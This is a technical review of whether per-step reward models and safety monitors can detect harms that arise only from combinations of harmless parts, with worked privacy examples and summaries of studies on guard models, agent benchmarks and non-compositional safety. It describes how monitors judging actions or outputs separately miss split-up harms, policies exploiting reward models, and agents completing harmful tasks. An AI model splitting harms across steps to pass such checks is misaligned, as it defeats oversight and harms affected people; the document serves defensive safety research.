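# Whether per-step reward models can capture interacting harms in language model outputs

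## Step scores, whole-output scores and harms that come from combinations

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the user's request and the text so far. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it might write.

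A reward model is a separate model that gives the policy's output a numerical score. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares the task to predicting how many stars a customer gave from the text of the review. Developers build reward models because human judgement is expensive. People rate a limited number of outputs, and the reward model learns to imitate their ratings, then does most of the scoring. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way.

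The score can be used as a reward in training. The algorithm changes the policy to raise the average reward over all possible responses, weighted by their probability. In practice, it samples a response, works out which change to the policy's parameters would make each token more likely, and scales that change by the reward. A single reward for the whole response scales the change for every token equally. If the response contains a polite greeting and a dangerous sentence, the update pushes the probabilities of both in the same direction, and the algorithm needs many samples to separate their effects on the reward. Researchers call dividing a reward among the steps that contributed to it credit assignment.

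The other use leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates several candidates, and the reward model picks the best one ("best-of-N") or blocks the bad ones. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) combines selection and blocking. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, rejects any candidate with a safety score under 0.95, and a separate reward model ranks the rest. "Safety hacking" occurs when the top-ranked candidate has passed the filter but is still unsafe.

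### Scoring the result and scoring the steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished output. A process reward model scores each step, which may be a token, a sentence, a line of reasoning or an agent's action. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) gives the score of step t as σ(f(x, s₁, …, s_t)), where f is a learned function of the problem x and every step up to and including t, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The scorer therefore reads the prefix, which is everything in the conversation and the response up to and including that step, so it can judge the step in context.

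Authors differ on what a step score means. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use it to mean the probability that the step is correct, and note that others use it to mean the probability that the partial solution will end in a correct answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the second definition. Under that definition, the score is a value, which is the expected final reward when a given policy continues from a given prefix, so it depends on the policy.

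*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, is the standard reference for process reward models. The researchers had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, one step per line, and asked human labellers to mark each line positive, negative or neutral. The labels used in training run only up to the first wrong line. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current process model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because these were the most informative for training it. The final training set held about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The outcome model used for comparison was trained only on whether each final answer was right.

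The team then used each model to pick the best of many candidate solutions. They multiplied the process model's step scores to get a single score for each solution, the probability that every step is correct. With 1,860 candidates per problem, the process model's pick was right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat the outcome model at every number of candidates, and the gap widened as the number grew. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model scored 63.8%, and choosing the most common answer scored 61.3%.

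The two models had different training data, which makes that comparison hard to interpret. The team therefore also trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions, using the large process model instead of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results at every data size. An earlier study of grade-school mathematics by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had found that the two methods led to about equal final performance. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference in findings to the amount of supervision. They say that a small amount of step-level supervision matches a large amount of outcome supervision, and surpasses it when scaled up.

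This method had three attractions for people working on safety. A step label shows where a solution went wrong, which makes credit assignment easier. The method also rewards reasoning that a person has endorsed line by line, instead of whatever reasoning happens to reach the right answer. And safety methods often reduce performance, whereas this one improved it, which the paper calls a "negative alignment tax". But the team did not train the solution-writing model against its reward model, and it left open how far the results extend beyond mathematics. Mathematics also suits step labels unusually well, since a derivation fails because some line in it fails, and a labeller can point to that line.

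### Process reward models since then

Zheng and colleagues (2025) list uses of step scores in code, translation, robotics, medicine and web agents, both for choosing among outputs and for training. The amount of labelling remained a complaint, because solutions in two common benchmarks average 7.1 and 13.4 steps and each step needs a label. Much recent work therefore produces labels automatically. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, derive them from the internal routing of a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks). They use the trained scorer to find the weakest step of a solution, keep everything before it and have the policy rewrite the rest. The average gain over the best competing process model was about 1.5 points. It is harder to establish how far the leading commercial models depend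 on step scores, because *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the training recipe of its o1 and o3 reasoning models.

Scoring agents brought a new difficulty because the evidence about a step may lie outside the text. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose process reward models on data-analysis agents and found that they did no better than majority voting. In one case, the agent's code ran and reported a saved map. The scorer marked the step correct, although the image lacked the buffer zone the agent claimed to have drawn. The paper's own scorer checks the files before it gives a score.

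Safety teams have adopted the same approach. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model that reads an agent's run so far and judges the next tool call before it executes. On two benchmarks of attacks on agents, the model cut the attacks' mean success rate by 77.3%, while the agents' usefulness fell by 2.8 points.

In *AURA*, Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) come closest to addressing combined harms. Their opening example is a man who is driving and wants to answer a text message. Each activity is fine on its own, but an assistant that helps him reply immediately puts him in danger. They built about 2,550 situations around pairs of human activities and generated reasoning of up to seven steps for each query. GPT-4o then labeled every step for coherence and safety, given the situation, the query and all earlier steps. The scorer they trained on these labels reached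 an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.82 on safety, compared with 0.65 for the best earlier safety model they tried.

In use, AURA generates up to eight responses, averages the step scores of each and keeps the one with the highest average. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of responses that a judge model found at least as safe as the reference answers rose from 0.28 to 0.71. The full system also has the policy criticise its own drafts, and without that stage the share was 0.34, so the step scores account for at most part of the gain. More importantly, the scorer misjudged over 28% of the physical-harm cases sampled for the error analysis. It repeatedly failed on cases involving two activities at once, such as discussing a film while driving or glancing at a phone, even though the dataset was built around such cases and the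 scorer was given the whole situation.

### Two postcodes and two birth dates

In a smaller example, an assistant holds four facts. Facts *a* and *b* are one person's postcode and birth date, and *c* and *d* are another person's. Each fact is worth 3 to a user who needs it. No single fact identifies anyone, but a matched pair (*a* with *b*, or *c* with *d*) does, and that counts as a harm of 10. The last column of the table shows the total penalty at a flat rate of 5 per fact.

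| Facts released | Worth to the user | Harm | Worth minus harm | Charge at 5 per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| *a*, *c* | 6 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| *a*, *b* | 6 | 10 | −4 | 10 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 9 | 10 | −1 | 15 |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 12 | 20 | −8 | 20 |

An additive penalty is the sum of fixed amounts, one for each step. The flat charge is one such penalty. It matches the harm when the assistant releases *a* and *b*, but is too high for *a* and *c*, which hurt nobody. No other choice of amounts solves this. To be correct for single facts, the penalty must be zero for *a* and zero for *b*, so it is also zero for the two together, where the harm is 10. An interacting harm is one whose size for a combination differs from the sum of the harms of its parts. The combined harm can also be smaller than that sum. For example, repeating a postcode already on the page adds little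 or no harm.

### Where the parts can lie

In the simplest case, both facts appear in a single response. If the assistant writes *a* in its first sentence and *b* in its fourth, any scorer that reads the response through the fourth sentence has both facts in its input. AURA's driver is another example of this case.

The parts of a harmful combination may instead be spread across the actions of one run, the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results on one task. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks of this sort for agents that operate a computer. In each task, the instruction and every screen are harmless individually, but the instruction and all the screens together are harmful. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. Her client record says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and a different page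 lists the session as a 40 °C hot tub. General-purpose agents built on open-weight and flagship models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user stated the hazard in one sentence, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI stayed at or below 3.6%, though three of the five configurations did so partly by leaving tasks unfinished, including harmless ones.

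Those figures describe agents, but the team also ran a test that applies directly to scorers. They gave a DeepSeek model individual pages from each task and asked whether it was safe to proceed. When the model saw only the page about the person, or only the page about the item, its answers did not distinguish dangerous tasks from their safe twins (a discrimination score of 0.00 on average). When it saw the full set of pages, the score was between 0.88 and 0.92. A monitor that judges actions one by one also sees only part of the task at a time, and *PASTABench* (2026) describes existing guard models as typically working that way. *BraveGuard* (2026) instead labels each run only as a whole.

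Finally, the parts may be in separate outputs that no single scorer receives together. For example, the assistant gives *a* to one user on Monday and *b* to another on Thursday, and the two users share what they received. Better training doesn't help here, because the scorer's input on Thursday is the same whether or not anyone released *a* on Monday. It must therefore return the same score in both cases, and in one of them the score is wrong by 10.

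### Representing, learning and training

Whether step scores can capture interacting harms depends on three things. The first is what a step scorer can represent. A step's score need not be fixed, because a scorer that reads the prefix can take earlier steps into account. It can assign 10 to *b* if *a* has already appeared and 0 if it has not, so its total matches the harm in every row of the table, although it arbitrarily attributes the harm to whichever fact comes last. A scorer that reads each step alone cannot adjust its scores in this way.

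AURA's trouble with the driver suggests that a scorer does not necessarily learn to use the context it has. Design choices can also make harmful combinations harder to detect. *SFCoT* (2026) scores the safety of each reasoning step as a weighted sum of three parts. Only one part, with a weight of 0.2, relates the step to the wider reasoning, so context can move the score by at most a fifth of its range. StepGuard's training data come from plans with one designated unsafe action, and Zheng and colleagues discard any plan without a unique one. This probably excludes plans in which the danger builds up gradually and no single action is to blame, though a plan in which *b* is unsafe because *a* came before it could still qualify.

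A scorer that ranks finished answers well may still work badly as a training reward, because training will push the policy towards whatever the scorer overrates. Gadetsky and colleagues used a conventionally trained process reward model as the reward for mathematics, and the policy soon learned to exploit it. Even a scorer with no errors to exploit causes trouble if its penalty has the wrong form. Suppose the reward is the total value of the released facts minus a fixed penalty for each. With a penalty of 5, the best policy releases nothing, and with a penalty of 2 it releases all four facts and identifies two people. The best response in the example, one fact about each person for a net value of 6, is never the single best choice under any fixed penalty. Penalties that differ between facts can produce it, for instance a very high penalty on both postcodes and none on either birth date, but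 then a user who needs only a postcode gets nothing.

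## Testing whether a harm is the sum of its parts

Fixed penalties failed for the two postcodes and two birth dates because the harm came from pairs of facts. In a real application, the developer has no table of harms, so they have to test whether the parts interact. The developer lists the parts, which may be facts, sentences or actions. A person or a trusted model then judges the harm of every subset, including the empty one. Simple arithmetic on those judgements separates the harm of single parts from the harm of combinations.

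### Interaction terms

Write h(*ab*) for the harm of releasing *a* and *b* and nothing else, and h(none) for the harm of releasing nothing. The interaction term for the pair is

h(*ab*) − h(*a*) − h(*b*) + h(none)

The last item accounts for any harm already in the conversation before the assistant adds anything. Both h(*a*) and h(*b*) include that starting level, so subtracting both removes it twice, and it has to be added back once. For one person's postcode and birth date, the term is 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10. For two different people's postcodes, it is 0.

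Larger groups follow the same pattern, known as inclusion-exclusion. For a group S, take every subset T of S and add its harm if the number of parts left out is even, or subtract it if that number is odd:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) h(T), summed over all T contained in S

For three parts, the term is h(*abc*) − h(*ab*) − h(*ac*) − h(*bc*) + h(*a*) + h(*b*) + h(*c*) − h(none). Adding the terms for all subsets of S gives exactly h(S). A constant for the starting level plus a fixed amount for each part can therefore match the harm only if every term for two or more parts is zero.

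The four facts have 16 subsets, each with its own term. Only the terms for *a* with *b* and *c* with *d* are nonzero, and each is 10. Releasing all four facts causes a harm of 20, but the four-way term is 20 − 40 + 20 − 0 + 0 = 0 because the two pairs already account for all of that harm.

Judging the subsets is harder than doing the arithmetic, because someone has to delete the other parts, and what remains may no longer make sense. If one sentence names a drug and the next gives "its" lethal dose, deleting the first leaves "its" with nothing to refer to, so each part has to be reworded to stand alone. The formula also doesn't account for the order of the parts. Where order matters, as it may with a warning that comes before or after an instruction, the judge has to score each order separately.

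Errors in the judgements also add up. If each judgement is typically off by 1 and the errors are independent, a pairwise term is typically off by 2, a three-way term by about 2.8, and a ten-way term by 32.

The result also depends on what h measures. Suppose two unrelated sentences each have a 0.5 probability of causing the same accident. Together they cause it with probability 0.75. If h is the probability of an accident, the interaction term is −0.25, even though neither sentence changes the effect of the other. If h is minus the logarithm of the probability of no accident, the two harms add up exactly. The developer therefore has to choose a scale for h before interpreting the interaction terms.

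### Conjunctive, redundant and mitigated harms

Two parts can interact in several ways. The table gives three, with the additive score that fits each one best.

| Case | Neither part | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction term | Best additive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive: a postcode and a birth date | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 | −2.5 + 5 (first) + 5 (second) |
| Redundant: the same secret told twice | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 2.5 + 5 (first) + 5 (second) |
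| Mitigated: a false claim and a correction | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | −9 | 2.25 + 5.5 (first) − 4.5 (second) |

Suppose a developer penalizes each part for the harm it does alone. As before, this misses the conjunctive harm entirely. In the redundant case, the total penalty is 20 when the true harm is 10, because the policy is penalized twice for revealing the same secret. In the mitigated case, the penalty is 10 whether or not the correction follows, so a policy trained on it gains nothing by correcting itself.

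The developer could choose the charges differently, so that their sum comes as close as possible to the harm over all four subsets. Take the conjunctive case, with the four subsets equally likely and squared error as the measure of closeness. The average harm is 5 among the subsets that contain *a* and 0 among those that do not, so *a* gets a charge of 5, and so does *b*. The overall average harm is 2.5, which fixes the constant at −2.5. The best additive score is therefore

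−2.5 + 5*a* + 5*b*

where *a* and *b* are 1 if the assistant releases that fact and 0 if it does not. The score predicts −2.5 for neither fact, 2.5 for either one alone and 7.5 for both. The true values are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so every prediction is off by 2.5. (With two parts and equally likely subsets, the error is always a quarter of the interaction term.) The variance of the harm is 18.75, and the errors account for 6.25 of it, so the additive score explains two thirds.

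Two thirds looks respectable on a validation report, and the score ranks the harmful pair highest, so a cut-off on the total could pick it out. As a training penalty, however, the score deducts 5 for each fact, the same flat rate at which the best policy released nothing.

The figure of two thirds also depends on the four subsets being equally likely. If the assistant always releases both facts or neither, a penalty of 5 for each fact fits perfectly, because the data contain no case where only one fact is released. Validation on ordinary outputs can therefore miss an interaction, and the error appears later, when training pushes the policy towards releasing one fact at a time. The developer should construct the subsets deliberately instead of relying on ordinary outputs to include them.

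In the mitigated case, the best additive score creates a different problem because it subtracts 4.5 from the predicted harm for any correction, even when there is no false claim to correct. A policy trained on that score could increase its reward by correcting claims that nobody made.

An additive score is useless for some harms. Suppose an assistant can give a plant operator two instructions, to stop a pump and to close a valve. Doing both or neither is safe, but doing only one damages the equipment, at a harm of 10. This pattern is called exclusive-or. The average harm is 5 with the first instruction and 5 without it, and the same is true of the second, so the best additive score assigns zero to each instruction. That leaves a constant score of 5, which is wrong by 5 every time and explains none of the variance. The interaction term is 0 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −20.

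### Harms that need three parts

Suppose an assistant can reveal an employee's department, job title and starting year. Any two of these facts fit several people, but all three fit only one, and identifying that person is a harm of 10. Each fact alone and each pair has a harm of 0, so every pairwise term is 0. The three-way term is 10, but measuring it requires judging all three facts together. A developer who tests every pair but not all three together will conclude that the facts are safe to reveal together.

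An additive score also explains less of the variance in harm as the number of parts grows. If a harm requires all k parts and every subset of them is equally likely, the best additive score explains k/(2^k − 1) of the variance, which is two thirds for two parts, 43% for three and about 1% for ten.

Harms of this kind occur in working agents. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, ran the subset test on an agent's harness, the software around the language model that holds its memory, prompts, reusable skills and tools. Some agents now revise these components themselves as they gain experience. The team used existing self-improvement methods to produce updates for an agent built on the Qwen3-32B model, with no attacker involved. They gave the agent the same request with neither of two updates, with each one alone, and with both.

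In the paper's example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the stored bank accounts, and another adds an account to the agent's memory. Neither update is a problem alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

The team kept a case only if the original agent was safe and if, with either update alone, it stayed safe and still did its task. In 43 of these cases, the two updates together led to a violation: 22 of 157 on the AgentDojo benchmark, 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench and 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench. The team then tested every combination of updates within sets of three, and found failures in 15 of 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench. In all 18, the agent was safe with no updates, any one update or any two, so testing every pair would not have revealed the failure.

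The rates are weak evidence of how common such failures are, and the paper states that it does not estimate prevalence. All of the AgentDojo cases come from combining 60 variants of one refund-calculation request with a pool of eleven updates, so the 22 failures there may be a few clashes that recur. The study could also find only conjunctive harms, because its entry rule excluded cases in which one update was dangerous alone and a second made it safe.

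### The cost of testing every subset

Twenty parts form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets of all sizes. Testing all the pairs takes 211 judgements, including the empty set and the single parts, and adding the triples brings the total to 1,351. Both are feasible with a model as the judge, and perhaps with people. Testing every subset is infeasible, and each additional part doubles the number of subsets.

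A developer who knows the subject can often test fewer combinations. In the privacy example, the developer might assume that only facts about the same person can identify that person. If 20 facts describe ten people, two facts each, that leaves ten pairs to test instead of 190. The assumption fails if two of the people are married, since one spouse's address is usually the other's.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of combinations by considering only those that take at most one item from each component. Three components of 20 items each give 3 × 20² = 1,200 pairs and 20³ = 8,000 triples, or 9,200 combinations in all, compared with over a quintillion subsets of the 60 items. But 9,200 is still a lot for an agent that keeps changing, and each new item adds another 440.

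They therefore test combinations only when they arise. Their monitor records which items have acted together, and a small language model adds groups that seem likely to do so. When every member of a recorded group is active in the same decision, a safety check runs before the action takes effect. The monitor checked between 20.1% and 33.6% of the agent's proposed actions, depending on the benchmark. It let through 3 of the 43 pairwise failures, whereas checking every action let through 1. It added 19.8 to 32.5 seconds per task, compared with 80.5 to 139.5 seconds for checking every action.

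The weakness is that a group missing from the record never triggers a check. On AgentDojo, a narrower search for likely groups increased missed failures from 2 to 4. A wider search still missed 2 and raised the share of actions checked from 33.6% to 47.6%.

### Spera's theorem

The claim that safe parts need not make a safe whole also has a formal version in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026), which describes an AI system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule lists capabilities that, when all present, make others available. Applying the rules to an agent's initial capabilities until nothing new appears gives the full set it can reach, called its closure. The agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

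The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union, and a single example proves it. The example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and its only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can reach nothing else, but an agent with both can reach f. This is the conjunctive case again if u₁ is knowing someone's postcode, u₂ is knowing their birth date and f is identifying them.

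The example is as small as possible, since it takes at least three capabilities for two safe sets to together reach a separate forbidden one. Spera presents this simplicity as a strength and acknowledges that the phenomenon was already known in logic programming and in computer security, where attackers combine harmless permissions. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents proven safe individually can behave unsafely as a group. Their paper is mainly about the limits of what algorithms can decide about an agent.

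Spera says that the failure cannot arise in a "pairwise" model, which is a graph whose arrows each run from one capability to one other, so that having the first is enough to get the second. In such a graph, a combined set can reach only what at least one of its members can reach alone, so two safe sets always have a safe union. This does not mean that testing agents in pairs is useless, because "pairwise" describes the arrows between capabilities and not the number of agents tested.

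Testing the two agents jointly, however, works in the counterexample, because applying the rule to their pooled capabilities produces f. Spera's own criterion for groups of agents also pools capabilities. Its test is whether the union contains a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. Joint tests of two agents fail only when the harm needs more than two of them, as when the department, the job title and the starting year are each held by a different agent.

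The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee based on a reward model that scores each part in isolation, but it does not apply to one that also takes the earlier parts as input.

Spera also offers evidence that rules with several preconditions are common. Of 900 recorded runs of tool-using agents from two public datasets, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities together. That figure counts dependencies of every kind, most of them presumably harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The paper lists a replication on two more datasets as pending.

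Some of the surrounding claims are wrong. One is that the number of reachable capabilities shows diminishing returns, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The paper's own counterexample contradicts this. The closure of u₁ alone has one capability, as does the closure of u₂ alone, but the closure of both together has three. The interaction term is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = +1, and diminishing returns would require it to be zero or negative. The paper's guarantee for acquiring capabilities one at a time, always taking the one that adds most, depends on diminishing returns, so it fails too.

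The worked example in a companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), has a similar problem. It describes a telephone company's billing agent and payment agent, which are supposedly safe alone but together can export customer accounts in bulk. Under the paper's rules as printed, any agent that can classify a customer's request and look up the customer gains access to both billing and payment records, which together allow the forbidden export. Both agents have these abilities, so each is already unsafe alone. The theorem still holds because it needs only one valid example, but the case shows how easily an error in judging a single part can look like an interaction.

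### The same result in Datalog

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the framework into Datalog, a database language in which if-then rules derive new facts from stored ones. Each capability becomes a fact and each rule becomes a Datalog rule, with an extra rule that derives "forbidden" from any forbidden capability. The system is unsafe exactly when the program can derive "forbidden". The theorem then has a one-line proof. Given the rule "if p₁ and p₂, then q", a database containing only p₁ does not yield q, nor does one containing only p₂, but their union does.

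The translation works in both directions, so methods that database researchers developed for Datalog also apply here, including some that update a result after a small change without recomputing everything. The derivation also explains the result. In the privacy example, it would show that "forbidden" came from *a* and *b*, or from *c* and *d*, which are the two minimal unsafe sets.

The translation also shows the framework's limits. Datalog rules of this type are monotone, meaning that adding facts can produce new conclusions but never remove old ones. Spera shows that such rules therefore cannot express whether the number of facts is even, because the answer changes with each new fact. For the same reason, the framework cannot represent the pump and the valve, or the false claim with its correction, where adding a part makes the output safer. It can represent conjunctive harms, and also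 redundant ones, with one rule for each telling of the secret, but it does not capture the sizes of the harms. To distinguish a harm of 20 from a harm of 10, the program would need a separate forbidden fact for each person identified.

Testing takes far fewer judgements when a harm is monotone. If a judge finds all 20 parts safe together, every one of the million subsets is also safe, and no further judgements are needed. If the full set is unsafe, the developer removes the parts one at a time, leaving a part out if the rest is still unsafe and putting it back if not. After at most 21 judgements, the remaining parts form a minimal unsafe set.

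With the four facts, removing *a* and then *b* leaves *c* and *d*, which are still unsafe together. Removing either *c* or *d* makes the remainder safe, so the first pass finds that pair. A second pass without *c* finds *a* and *b*. Confirming that a suspected group of k parts is minimal takes k + 1 judgements, one for the whole group and one with each member missing. Spera classes confirming minimality as coNP-complete, which would make it intractable in general on standard assumptions, but k + 1 quick closure computations solve it. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long, because there may be exponentially many.

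None of these shortcuts is safe when one part of a response can offset another. A judge who sees the false claim together with its correction scores the response at 1 and may pass it, and the shortcut then treats every part as safe. But a reader who stops before the correction, or who reads a summary that omits it, suffers the full harm of 10.

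## Deciding how much of the output the scorer reads

When tests reveal an interaction, the developer needs a scorer that reads enough of the output to detect it. The scorer can read each step alone, each step along with the output before it, or the finished output.

A scorer that reads each step alone can only produce an additive penalty, with all the errors described above. A scorer that reads the finished response can account for any combination in it, but its single score comes too late to stop a harmful response halfway. A prefix scorer, which reads each step together with the steps before it, gives a score at every step. In the privacy example those scores added up to the exact harm, and prefix scores can add up to any other penalty on a response in the same way.

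Including the conversation in the prefix matters because half of a harmful pair may be in an earlier message. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, for instance, evaluates a response together with the conversation that led to it.

### Step scores that add up to any penalty

Let F be the reward for a response, with harm counted as negative, so that F(*ab*) = −10. For an unfinished response, let F be the reward if the response stopped there. Each step's score is the change it makes:

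score of step t = F(prefix with step t) − F(prefix before it)

For a response of three steps, the scores add up to

[F(y₁) − F(empty)] + [F(y₁y₂) − F(y₁)] + [F(y₁y₂y₃) − F(y₁y₂)] = F(y₁y₂y₃) − F(empty)

Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel (a telescoping sum). If F(empty) is 0, the total equals the penalty on the whole response for any F and any number of steps. A prefix scorer can therefore represent any interacting harm within one response.

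| Response, in order | Step scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 0, −10 | −10 |
| *b*, *a* | 0, −10 | −10 |
| *a*, *c*, *b*, *d* | 0, 0, −10, −10 | −20 |
| False claim, correction | −10, +9 | −1 |
| Stop the pump, close the valve | −10, +10 | 0 |

As the first two rows show, the blame still falls on whichever fact comes last. If the user asked for the birth date and the assistant volunteered the postcode first, the penalty falls on the answer the user wanted. Dividing the blame equally would give each fact −5.

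The values of F for unfinished responses cancel in the total, so the developer can change them to shift the penalty between steps without changing the total. Suppose a policy always releases *a* first and then adds *b* half the time. If F for an unfinished response is the expected final reward, it is −5 after *a*. F for the empty response is still set to 0, so *a* scores −5 and *b* scores another −5. If the policy stops after *a*, the end-of-text token scores +5 and the total is 0, as it should be. The developer could also set F to 0 until the last token, which would then receive the whole penalty.

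Bahdanau and colleagues used differences of this kind in 2016 to train text generators. *BERT as a Teacher* (Schmidt and Hofmann, 2020) points out that these differences can distribute credit badly. BLEU, a common measure of text quality, counts how many of the output's word sequences also occur in a reference text and divides by the output's length. If every word is right, the score is 1 after the first word and stays at 1, so the first word gets all the reward and the rest get none. The rewards add up to the correct total, but the policy learns nothing from them about the later words.

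Schmidt and Hofmann instead gave each word a reward that depends on the whole sentence. They used BERT, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words on both sides of it, and rewarded each word for how closely its numbers matched those in a reference. This kind of scorer has to wait for the end of the sentence, but it can penalize *a* for a *b* that comes later. A scorer limited to the prefix can do that only by predicting *b*.

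### What trained scorers return for unfinished responses

The identity shows what a prefix scorer can represent, but ordinary training does little to make the scorer learn it. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of finished responses, with the better one labeled. The standard Bradley-Terry method raises σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the score and σ maps the difference to a probability. It uses only the score at the last token of each response.

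Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can be optimal by this standard and still give unfinished responses any score. Their example is a model that returns 0 for every unfinished response and the correct score once the response is complete.

One technique leaves the policy unchanged and uses a reward model to steer its choice of each token. The software scores the prefix with each candidate token added, multiplies the score by a constant, and adds the result to the token's log-probability. If the reward model gives every incomplete output a score of zero, the policy writes as it would without steering until the last token. By then it may already have released two facts that are harmful together.

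To fix this, they train on prefixes of every length. Each prefix gets the label of the response it came from, because people would find half-written responses hard to compare directly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that a response beginning with one beats a response beginning with the other. In the privacy example, *a* would get a low score if responses in the data that began with *a* often went on to *b*.

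The remedy has a theoretical drawback. Its token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different policies, one trained for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes a token shorter, so the procedure does not match any single policy that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce. Rashid and colleagues nonetheless found in their experiments that it performed better than earlier steering methods and about as well as fine-tuning the policy.

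### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) took pairs of responses, cut each response in half, and checked whether a reward model gave the better response a higher score at the midpoint. Conventionally trained models did so between 48.0% and 60.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling adds two terms to the usual training loss. "Lookahead consistency" is the squared difference between the score at each token and the score at the last one. "Smoothness" is the squared difference between the scores of neighbouring tokens. For both terms, training holds the later score fixed and moves only the earlier one towards it.

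The lookahead term is minimised when a prefix's score equals the average final score over the ways the response might continue, which is the prefix's value under the policy that generated the training data. Solving the smoothness term backwards from the last token gives the same value. The two terms correspond to the standard ways of learning values in reinforcement learning, with the lookahead term learning from final results and the smoothness term from the next step's estimate.

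With interacting harms, the correct score may fall by 10 at a single token. A smoothness term can largely preserve this sudden drop if training treats the later score as fixed. If training moved both scores, each would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, which would spread the drop over several tokens. Nikulkov still expects some conflict between smoothness and accuracy at important tokens, and controls it through the weight on each term.

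He trained the models on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping a tenth for testing. The table gives the share of test pairs ranked correctly for four of the seven base models.

| Base model | Half response, usual training | Half response, new method | Full response, usual training | Full response, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
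| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The gain on half responses is large for the bigger models but small for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. An earlier method, ImplicitPRM, reached 75.3% on half responses with that small model, but its accuracy on full responses fell to 79.8%.

We can learn little about combined harms from these figures. If a scorer can pick the better response 88.9% of the time from the first half, most of what separates the two responses is already visible there. A combined harm may leave no sign until its second part appears, in which case a good scorer's prediction should still be uncertain at the midpoint.

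One of Nikulkov's examples is closer to the question. A user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it, and the response gives 10 instead of 8. The new model's score drops sharply at that token and partly recovers over the later, correct numbers, while the usual model's scores are mostly noise. The 10 is an error only because it follows 3 and 5, so the scorer must have used the prefix. In another response, the score falls when the list continues to an eleventh number.

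He also used ProcessBench, which asks scorers to find errors in worked solutions, to test a version trained on mathematics. It learned only from final answers and reached an average F1 score of 44.9, against 43.2 for the best comparable method. A model trained on step labels reached 78.3. That model has 72 billion parameters, nine times as many, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, but learning to predict the final score is evidently not enough to identify the wrong step reliably.

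In reinforcement learning, the same model could supply both the final reward and the running estimates of value, which usually come from a separate model. This cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%, with similar reward scores.

The intermediate scores only approximate the averages they should equal, though the errors shrink as prefixes lengthen. The scores also depend on how the policy tends to continue. If most training responses that release *a* go on to release *b*, the model will penalise *a* even when a new policy stops there. In the telescoping sum, a later step cancels the penalty, but a filter that blocks any response whose running score falls too low would still block the harmless postcode.

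### Scorers that rate every next token at once

Steering a policy token by token requires a score for each candidate token. A flexible method adds each candidate to the prefix and runs the scorer again, which takes 50 runs for 50 candidates. A faster method runs the scorer once on the prefix and rates every possible next token from the result. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) show in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* that the faster method limits how a token's score can depend on what came before.

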